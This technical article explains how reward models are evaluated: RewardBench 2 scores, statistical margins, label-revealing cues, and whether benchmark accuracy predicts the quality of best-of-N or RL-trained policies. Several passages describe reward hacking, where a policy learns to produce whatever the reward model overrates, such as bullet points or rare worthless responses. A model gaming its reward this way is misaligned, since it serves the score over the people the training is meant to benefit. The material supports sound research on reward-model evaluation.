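For Ties, Malik's team wrote questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two requirements. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the right ones. If $C$ is the set of right answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones, the second requirement amounts to

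$$\min_{y\in C} r(y) - \max_{y\in W} r(y) \;>\; \max_{y\in C} r(y) - \min_{y\in C} r(y).$$

Suppose the right answers red, green and violet score 5.0, 4.2 and 3.9, and the wrong answer brown scores 1.5. The gap between brown and the lowest right answer is 2.4 and the spread among the right answers is 1.1, so the reward model meets both requirements. If red scores 7.0 instead, the spread grows to 3.1. The reward model still ranks every right answer above brown, but it fails the second requirement because the spread is now larger than the gap. A policy trained on those scores would gain more by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet, so it would learn to say "red" every time. Ai2's notes on the dataset give the same aim, that a model should separate right answers from wrong ones more strongly than it separates equally valid answers. This is the only domain in the benchmark where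 the size of a margin affects the score.

### Scores by domain

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties question carries nearly five times the weight of one Focus question. These are some of the highest-scoring models in the table that Malik and colleagues give:

| Model | Precise instructions | Maths | Factuality | Ties | Focus | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
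| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 82.1 |
| PGRM | 50.6 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 88.9 | 94.2 | 92.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 76.5 |

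Safety and Focus are close to solved for the leading fitted models, but precise instruction following is hard for all models. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.8 on Safety but only 37.2 on precise instruction following, not far above the 25 expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher on maths than the model with the best average, so a developer who wants a reward model for maths should look at the maths scores first.

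The leaderboard has changed since the benchmark launched in June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the leaders then, according to The Letter Two's *Ai2's RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025), but its score of 77.7 puts it seventh in the paper's table. The judge models in that table date from 2025 and have since had successors. By mid-2026, Wizwand's aggregator page, *reward modeling*, listed a score of 92.1. The page gives no method for that score, so it is unconfirmed, but it is reason enough not to treat 84.1 as the current record.

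The ranking also doesn't hold for every kind of request. On the personalised questions that Ma and colleagues collected, the top-ranked model in the table above scored only 67 to 72%, and the older InternLM2-7B reward model beat it in two of three subjects.

### How much of a score is chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. If the reward model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

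$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 90% on 400 pairs has a standard error of 0.015 and a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 87% and 93%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. The leader's 66.3% on the 160 precise-instruction prompts has a margin of 7.3 points. If we treat the Ties score as an accuracy and combine the six domains, the leader's average of 84.1 has a margin of about 2.1 points, roughly as large as its lead over second place.

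The formula assumes that items are independent. Three comparisons that share a right response aren't, so RewardBench 2 has at most 1,865 independent items. When several items share a prompt, the developer should estimate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts.

The formula also breaks down when the reward model makes no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ pairs is $(1-e)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $e$ gives

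$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

known as the rule of three because ln 0.05 is about −3. With no errors in 500 pairs, an error rate as high as 0.6% is still plausible at 95% confidence. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 pairs without an error, and the limit would apply only to responses like those in the test.

Wrong labels can distort a reward model's score. In the earlier example of three unanimous judges, about 3.6% of the labels were wrong, so a perfect reward model would appear to make about 18 errors in 500 pairs. People should therefore recheck the pairs on which the reward model and the label disagree. They should also recheck a sample of the agreements, because correcting only the disagreements can raise the score but never lower it.

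### Comparing two reward models

Suppose reward model A scores 90% and reward model B scores 87%, each on its own set of 400 pairs. The 3-point difference has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so B might be better. One set may contain more pairs that are hard for every reward model.

Now suppose both take the same 400 pairs, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 342 | 18 |
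| **A wrong** | 6 | 34 |

The accuracies are still 90% and 87%. The 376 pairs on which both models were right or both were wrong don't show which model is better. Of the other 24, A was right on 18. If the models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 2% of the time (this is McNemar's test). Comparing the models pair by pair also shrinks the margin of error on the 3-point difference from 4.4 to 2.4 points, without extra labelling. Others can't do this calculation from published averages alone, so developers should also release the result on every item.

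Picking the best of many candidates also tends to inflate the winner's score. Malik's team evaluated more than 100 reward models. If 100 equally good models made independent errors, and each score had a margin of error of 2.1 points, the top score would be about 2.7 points too high by luck alone. Real reward models share many errors, which reduces this inflation. Scoring the winner again on fresh pairs removes it.

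### Test items the reward model has already seen

A reward model may do well on a test pair because its training data contained the same prompt, or even the same two responses. Malik's team checked the prompts in its benchmark against twenty widely used language model evaluations and found no overlap. This check can't rule out overlap with other developers' reward model training data, and anyone can now add the published benchmark to a training set, deliberately or by accident.

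A developer with access to the training data can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the test prompts. A second search will find paraphrases, using a model that converts texts with similar meanings into nearby vectors. The developer then removes every match from the test set and scores the reward model again. If accuracy was much higher on the matched items than on unmatched items of the same type, the reward model probably memorized them. The underlying language model may also have been trained on the items, but its training data is much larger and can seldom be searched this way.

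When the training data is secret, evaluators can instead write new items by the same method and compare the model's accuracy on the old and new items. This takes many items, since even with 400 of each, a drop from 90% to 85% has a margin of error of 4.6 points and is only just detectable. The new items may also be harder by chance. A reward model finished before the benchmark came out can serve as a control, because if its accuracy falls just as far, memorization isn't the cause.

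### Tuning to a public benchmark

A reward model can overfit a benchmark without being trained on its items. This happens when developers try different training data and settings and keep whatever raises the public score, which favors choices that suit that benchmark's prompts and formats. Comparing results on the two versions of RewardBench is one way to look for this.

Malik and colleagues report that scores on the second version are about 20 points lower than on the first. The drop alone isn't evidence that models were tuned to the first version, because the second has more candidates per prompt and harder questions. Malik's team also trained 120 reward models without aiming for a high benchmark score, and the 17 for which they report both scores dropped by between 15 and 32 points.

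A change in ranking is better evidence. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97 across the 17 models, but three of those models were deliberately bad, which stretched the range of scores. Without them, the correlation is still high, at about 0.90. The team found a weaker relationship among reward models from other developers, and suspects that some of those had been fitted to the first version.

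Two of the 17 may show how this can happen. Both started from the same language model. One learned only from the Skywork preference data, which its makers had selected to produce high scores on the benchmarks of the time, and the other learned from that data and a second, broader collection. The Skywork-only model led 88.3 to 85.9 on the first RewardBench but trailed 67.1 to 68.0 on the second. These are single training runs and the second gap is well within chance, so we can conclude only that the lead disappeared.

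The remedy is to tune on one set of items and report results on another. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which presents a system that writes evaluation instructions for judge models, dropped RewardBench 2's Ties domain, set aside 100 items from each of the other five for tuning, and reported results on the rest. This separation is sound, but it leaves only 60 precise-instruction items for the test, so an accuracy of 50% on those would have a margin of error of nearly 13 percentage points. A developer with a private held-out set can avoid this trade-off by tuning on the public benchmark and reporting results on the private set.

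### Surface cues that give away the label

Even a fresh, private test set can contain surface cues like the boxed answers in the first RewardBench's maths pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built an automatic search for such cues and tried it on RewardBench 2. A language model looks at examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for a response. Statistical tests identify the patterns that are associated with right or wrong responses, and the search keeps only those that still show that association on a separate part of the data.

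The odds ratio for each cue is the odds of the label among responses with the pattern, divided by the odds among responses without it. Precision is the share of responses with the pattern that have the label. Since three responses in four are wrong in most domains, a cue for wrong responses is informative only if its precision is well above 75%, and a cue for right responses only if its precision is well above 25%.

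| Domain | Cues found | Example | Label it goes with | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase, on a prompt about personal information | Right | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Right | 25.5 | 89% |
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Wrong | 6.39 | 82% |
| Maths | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Right | 22.7 | 86% |
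| Factuality | 3 | Section headings | Right | 2.83 | 47% |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Wrong | 2.00 | 84% |
| Precise instructions | 0 | | | | |

The paper's main text reports the odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in general, but its tables report it for the narrower pattern shown here.

The Focus result is the most worrying. Its precision of 82% is only modestly above the base rate of 75%, but together with the odds ratio it implies that responses of 300 words or fewer are right about 58% of the time, compared with 18% for longer ones. A reward model that slightly favoured short responses would therefore score higher, even if it ignored the prompt. The difference may arise because the language model was given a separate instruction to produce the wrong responses.

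The cues are harder to interpret in the Safety domain. The right answer there is a refusal, and refusals often contain apologies, so a reward model that responds to apologetic words is partly responding to what the domain is supposed to measure. Apologetic words also seem to be rare, because the cue's odds ratio and precision imply that responses without them are right about 24% of the time, almost the same as the base rate. The cue therefore can't be the main reason for scores above 90%. The larger problem is that refusing is never wrong in this domain. The fix is to add harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, where the right response is a helpful answer.

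The search found nothing among 95 candidate patterns for precise instructions. Malik's team had taken all four responses to each of those prompts from the same language model to keep their general quality equal, which may also have removed differences in style. Using one model for all the responses to a prompt is an easy precaution for anyone building a test set.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't run any reward model on these items, so their results show that the cues are in the data but not whether reward models use them. Their other experiments show that classifiers don't always use the cues in a dataset. They found ten cues in a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, then edited the cues out to see whether two trained classifiers changed their predictions. One classifier relied on nine of the cues and the other on six, and neither relied on the cue with the highest odds ratio.

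A developer can find out whether a reward model uses a cue by dividing the test set according to whether the cue favours the right response or the wrong one. RM-Bench, an earlier benchmark, is already divided this way. It reuses prompts from the first RewardBench and varies the length and formatting of the responses, so that the right response is the more elaborate one in the easy pairs and the plainer one in the hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces the scores of several reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gets 88.9% of the easy pairs right and 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM both led the first RewardBench when they came out. They score 49.3% and 55.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. Newer models can do much better. The top model in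 the RewardBench 2 table above gets 97.0% of the easy pairs and 86.5% of the hard ones right.

The identity of the language model that wrote a response can also be a cue. Malik's team had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that the reward models slightly favoured responses from the model they were built on or from related models. A developer can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for each model that wrote the right responses.

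Another check is to replace each prompt with an unrelated one. In the Focus domain, the wrong responses are reasonable answers to other questions, so without the original prompt a reward model's accuracy should be close to chance, which is 25%. If it stays well above that, the model is relying on some cue in the responses themselves. The developer can look for the cue by fitting a simple classifier to features such as length, headings, bullet points and common phrases. The developer can test a suspected cue more directly by editing it out of a response and scoring the response again. This method can also be used to search for biases that no test set contains.

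## Whether a good score predicts a good trained model

A test on held-out judgements measures how a reward model scores existing responses, but developers usually want the model to produce a better policy or select better responses. Testing that directly requires a separate training run and evaluation for every candidate reward model. A benchmark can replace this work only if its scores predict the outcome. Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well, but for reinforcement learning they mostly identify reward models that are too poor to use.

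### Choosing among sixteen responses

In the largest test of this kind, Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small instruction-trained model from Ai2, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven public evaluations covering maths, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each reward model scored the same responses, and the team graded the response it scored highest as Tulu's answer. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, so benchmark scores account for about three-quarters of the variation in results.

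Scores in the Factuality domain had the highest correlation with the average downstream result, and scores in the maths domain predicted results on maths and coding particularly well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, which the team attributes to having no downstream evaluation that needs those skills.

The figure of 0.87 comes from a single, fairly weak policy. The team also tried three stronger policies, but so many of their 16 responses to each prompt were correct that the reward model's choice hardly mattered. A developer with a strong policy should first count the prompts on which its responses differ in quality, because even a much better reward model will barely improve the result when 15 of the 16 responses are right.

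### Training on the same scores

Malik's team then used 17 of its own reward models to train the same Tulu policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine evaluations before this training. A version that Ai2 had trained on similar preference data without a reward model averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
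|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with preference labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, training prompts from Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the top row, the reward models' benchmark scores differ by 19 points, but the trained policies' scores differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and did best in best-of-16, yet they hardly improved the policy. The policy trained with the highest-scoring one, which scored 72.9 on the benchmark, reached 54.5. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

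The correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is 0.72 across all 17 runs, but −0.72 when the three reward models with flipped labels are left out. For the remaining 14, benchmark score still correlates positively with best-of-16 results, at 0.66. So the benchmark could detect a reward model that had learned reversed preferences, but a developer who used it to choose among the usable ones would have picked the worst one for training.

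Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to the reward model and the policy having come from different starting models. Those starting models, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were closely related, though, since they share a Llama base model and differ only in their later training. The team advises applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to the policy's own starting model, rather than downloading the reward model itself. That seems sensible, but the evidence comes from three reward models and one policy. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would look like a success.

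Other benchmarks would have been misleading in the same way. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One part tests agreement with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The other tests whether a reward model can tell correct from incorrect responses to questions from five existing benchmarks. When Malik's team ran the 17 reward models on PPE, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 63.7 to 64.6 on the correctness part, and none of the others scored above 61.6.

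PPE's makers checked their measures against policies trained with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy on a fixed set of preference pairs. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that such a check is limited because the training data never changes. In reinforcement learning the policy keeps writing new responses, and it can move towards whatever the reward model overrates. In 2024, Xueru Wen, Jie Lou and colleagues asked in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* whether accuracy on a benchmark predicts downstream performance at all. By early 2025 several teams had found that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a stronger policy.

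### Two judges with the same accuracy

Lai and colleagues found a sharper case with generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. They compared RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge, with the general-purpose Qwen3-14B. The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks, including 88.5 and 87.9 on RewardBench 2. (The team split each item into pairs, so these scores aren't comparable with the four-way scores in the previous section.) They then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent evaluations, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

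Lai's team examined the judges' reasons to find the difference. In the team's example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One response is kind and offers advice, and the other talks about the amygdala. A judge correctly picks the kind response, but its stated reason is that the response uses bullet points. The team calls this spurious correctness. To measure it, they had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation matched, then calculated the share of correct verdicts whose explanations did not match.

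| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE human preferences | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

A judge that rewards bullet points will agree with people as long as the better responses happen to have more of them. A policy trained on its verdicts will learn to add bullet points to everything, and the judge will then stop agreeing with people about which responses are better.

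The team proposes a stricter measure, the fidelity score, which is the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching explanation. For RRM-32B on HelpSteer3, it is 74.7% × 0.41, or 30.6%. Across the team's seven training runs, fidelity's correlation with the quality of the trained policy was 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy's was only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of that gap comes from the run that used RRM-32B. Without it, the published results give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still correlates more strongly, but with only six runs the difference could easily be due to chance.

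Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the team trained two sets of judges, rewarding one set for correct verdicts and the other only for correct verdicts with matching explanations. At 8 billion parameters, both kinds of judge had almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks, but the policy trained with the verdict-only judge averaged 57.6, while the policy trained with the other judge averaged 59.7. Using Qwen3-8B without this training as the judge produced a policy that averaged 58.1. Training Qwen3-8B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the resulting policy was, if anything, slightly worse.

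Two things weaken the case for fidelity. First, matching reasons are only indirect evidence of sound judgement, because a judge's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Second, the best policy in the study raised its average score from 53.9 to 61.7 but gained only on the three conversation benchmarks, which language models usually grade. It fell by up to 1.4 points on the other five, which cover maths, science, coding and precise instructions. The judges trained on Gemini's explanations may have taught the policy to produce what other language models rate highly. Fidelity also can't be measured for a fitted reward model, which gives a number without reasons.

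### Accurate scores that are too flat

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be a poor teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses that a policy is likely to give to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

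where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to prompt $x$.

PPO and its relatives are policy-gradient methods. They raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of the rest. In the simplest kind of policy, where each response has its own adjustable weight, training changes that weight at the rate

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big).$$

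Suppose a policy gives three responses to a prompt, each a third of the time, and two reward models score them:

| Response | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Poor | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one wrong by scoring the poor response above the fair one. Under A, the weight of the good response rises at a rate of ⅓ × 0.01, or 0.003. Under B, it rises at ⅓ × 0.5, or 0.167, which is 50 times as fast. True quality also improves about 35 times as fast under B at the start of training, despite the error.

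Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem if these were the only responses. But suppose A also gives −1 to gibberish and 1 to a superb answer, both of which this policy almost never writes. A's scores then already range from −1 to 1, with nearly all of that range taken up by differences involving these rare responses. Putting every reward model on the same overall scale, as Razin's team did in its experiments, would leave A's scores just as close together on the responses the policy usually writes.

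Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to increase the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to gains in true quality as well as in the score, however accurate the reward model is. They also prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training is arbitrarily slow, and an almost wholly inaccurate one with which training is fast because it gives a high score to one good response. This second proof covers only the simple kind of policy in the example and relies on reward models built for the purpose. It shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee fast training, but it doesn't show how often real reward models fail in this way.

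To see whether it matters in practice, the team trained a small policy, Pythia-2.8B, with a reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. It fitted five reward models to preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The proportion of pairs written by the policy itself ran from all of them to none, and the others came from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together so that the ranking stayed the same. These were the extremes:

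| Reward used in training | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted only to UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on some fitted reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The second correlation is negative partly because of the squeezed gold reward, which the team had designed to be accurate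 but to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the improvement, 0.94.

Accuracy still matters, because when training continued longer, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the fitted reward models and could fall. In a second experiment, with public reward models and several policies, the least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the gold reward. The best reward model also differed between policies.

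In the table's accuracy columns, the reward model fitted to UltraFeedback is 13 points ahead on other models' responses, as used in a conventional benchmark, but 7 points behind on the policy's own responses. Razin's team found that reward models with this profile were poor at training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

Low variance might also explain why the Llama-based reward models failed to improve the Tulu policy, but nobody has reported the variance. Measuring it would only require scoring a few thousand Tulu responses with each reward model.

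### Which ranking errors do harm

Ranking accuracy counts all errors equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) use the same analysis of policy gradients to sort errors by their effect on training. An error's effect depends on how the response's score compares with the policy's average score and how likely the policy is to give that response.

An error does little harm if the response still scores below the policy's average, because training will make that response rarer. The exception is an excellent response, which the policy then fails to learn. An error on a response that the policy almost never gives also has little effect at first. The team proved this for a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the response has to be. Rare errors with very high scores can eventually determine the outcome of training, as the next section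 explains.

Errors in a reward model do harm when they give a bad response too high a score. If the bad response scores above the best one, the policy may learn to produce it, which is ordinary reward hacking. Even a middling score can do damage if the policy already gives the bad response often, because the policy may keep giving it for a long time before training finds anything better.

For the same reason, some errors in the reward model help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The policy's average reward is −0.62. With accurate scores, the best response's weight rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28. The policy comes to produce mostly the mediocre response. As its average reward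 climbs towards 0.8, the best response's advantage shrinks towards 0.2 and its probability falls. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, training moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best response is rare enough. The effect weakens or disappears when the two responses are so alike that learning one helps with learning the other.

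A training run with real prompts showed the same stalling. The team asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb, in the same response. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half marks for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, whereas giving marks only for meeting both could get it to learn both. In some cases, though, half marks worked well even when the constraints differed greatly in difficulty.

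From this analysis the team derives harm-aware accuracy. For each test item $i$, let $y_i^+$ be the right response, $y_{i,k}^-$ the wrong ones, and $\bar V(x_i)$ the average score of responses sampled from the policy:

$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_k r(x_i,y_{i,k}^-) \;<\; \max\big\{r(x_i,y_i^+),\,\bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt have an average score of 3. If the right response scores 1 and the wrong one scores 2, that is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the wrong one scores 4 instead, it is an error under both.

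The team trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, running every combination three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually gave up less of the possible improvement. Giving more weight to items whose responses the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. But no version reached a rank correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so for any single policy, even harm-aware accuracy's correlation isn't significantly different from zero. All the measures did markedly worse when the team calculated them on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts.

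Harm-aware accuracy can also be high for a reward model that ranks responses badly. If the test responses come from weaker models than the policy, they may all score below the policy's average, and the reward model then gets 100% whatever order it puts them in. A developer who uses the measure should also report ordinary accuracy, so that readers can see how many errors harm-aware accuracy does not count.

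ArmoRM was the main gold reward in both of these studies, and on RM-Bench it does little better than guessing when the better response is the plainer one. Some of the measured improvement may therefore be more elaborate formatting. Both teams saw similar patterns when they repeated their work with another gold reward, and Shang's team also saw them with a GPT model as judge. These checks make the patterns more credible, but none of the graders was human.

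### Testing a reward model on the policy it will serve

Benchmark scores are well suited to choosing a reward model for best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method. Rewards that differ only slightly do no harm. Best-of-N also leaves the policy unchanged, so the developer can sample and test the same kind of responses in advance. A developer can shortlist reward models by their benchmark scores in the relevant domain, then compare the finalists on the policy's own responses at the N they plan to use.

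Benchmark scores are a good basis for rejecting low-scoring reward models for reinforcement learning, but not for choosing among high-scoring ones. Malik's team found that differences between RewardBench 2 scores above about 50 did not predict which matched reward model would train the better policy. The developer should consider only reward models built on the policy's own lineage, or build one, and then test the candidates on the policy.

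The test that takes the least work needs no labels. The developer samples, say, 16 responses to each of 300 training prompts, scores them with every candidate reward model, puts the scores on a common scale and measures the variance of each candidate's scores on each prompt. A policy will learn slowly from a candidate that barely separates the responses on most prompts. The developer can reuse the same 4,800 responses to test new candidates and to compute the averages for harm-aware accuracy. High variance alone doesn't show that a reward model is good, since it can give responses widely different scores and still rank them wrongly.

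People then need to label pairs of these responses. Fewer of the pairs will be clear cases than on a public benchmark, because one policy's responses to a prompt tend to resemble each other, and accuracy will be lower. At an accuracy of 66%, 400 pairs give a margin of error of 4.6 points. That is enough to detect a reward model that does well only on other models' writing, but not to rank reward models with similar accuracy. If the candidate is a generative judge, someone should also read the reasons it gave for a sample of the pairs it got right.

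None of these measures has predicted results well enough to replace a trial. The developer should train the policy with the two or three remaining candidates, using the prompts and KL penalty planned for the real run, and repeat each trial to see how much results vary by chance. The reward can't be used to measure success, because in Lai's experiment it rose just as steadily for the policy that collapsed. Instead, the developer should have people grade the policy, or test it on tasks with checkable answers, at several points, including the end of training. The trial should also be as long as the planned run. In Razin's experiments, policies trained with some fitted reward models did better early on than those trained with the gold reward, but levelled off sooner. A short trial therefore favours reward models that produce fast early gains over those that remain reliable.

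## Why errors too rare for the test set can decide the outcome

Suppose one in a thousand of a policy's responses is worthless, and a reward model scores these above all the others, which it ranks perfectly. The model misranks a random pair only when exactly one of the two responses is worthless. This happens in about 0.2% of pairs (2 × 0.001 × 0.999), so the model's ranking accuracy is about 99.8%.

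A developer who tests this model on 500 random pairs should expect one error and has a 37% chance of seeing none. The developer could also easily dismiss a single error as a labelling mistake, because even labels from three unanimous judges were wrong about 18 times in 500 in the earlier example.

Best-of-N returns a worthless response whenever at least one of the N is an exception, which has probability $1 - 0.999^N$. If the other responses range evenly in quality from 0 to 1, these are the results:

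| N | Chance of a worthless response | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 256 | 23% | 0.77 |
| 4,096 | 98% | 0.02 |

Average quality peaks at N = 31, and from about N = 700 upward, a single response picked at random would be better on average. The reward model and its accuracy are the same in every row. A test pair rarely includes an exception because it contains only two responses, but a sample of 4,096 usually includes at least one, and best-of-N always returns an exception when the sample has one.

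### A formula for best-of-N

A response's score quantile $u$ is the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. If no two responses tie, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at quantile $u$. The part of this curve near $u = 1$ is the tail calibration curve.

Best-of-N keeps the response with the highest quantile. That quantile is below $u$ only if all N quantiles are, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the density $N u^{N-1}$, so the average quality of the selected response is

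$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses uniform quantiles in this way to analyse best-of-N. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper with the method and builds on it. In the opening example, $Q(u)$ is $u/0.999$ up to the 99.9th percentile and 0 above it, so the integral is $0.999^N \times N/(N+1)$, which gives the last column of the table.

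The density concentrates near $u = 1$ as N grows. At N = 64, nearly half of all selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. Ranking accuracy averages over the whole range, so it can be high even when the scores in that top 1% are wrong.

The same formula limits how much a rare defect can matter at small N. Take two reward models whose curves match except in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores, and call their results $V(N)$ and $V'(N)$. These can differ only when the selected response falls in that fraction, so

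$$|V(N) - V'(N)| \;\le\; \big(1-(1-\delta)^N\big)\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min}) \;\le\; N\delta\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min}),$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible quality. With $\delta = 0.001$, the difference is at most 1% of the range at N = 10 but can reach 63% at N = 1,000. A defect in the top fraction $\delta$ therefore stays nearly invisible until N approaches $1/\delta$.

Quality can start to fall well before that, though. At N = 31 in the opening example, the defect lowers quality by only 0.03 from the 0.97 that a perfect reward model would reach. But by then further responses add so little that even a small risk outweighs the gain. The best N in this example is about $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, or 32.

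Good quality at one N also doesn't guarantee good quality at a larger one. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of responses can show that quality keeps rising at values of N larger than the pool. With 32 sampled responses per prompt, a developer may see quality rise all the way to N = 32, but it may still collapse at N = 1,000.

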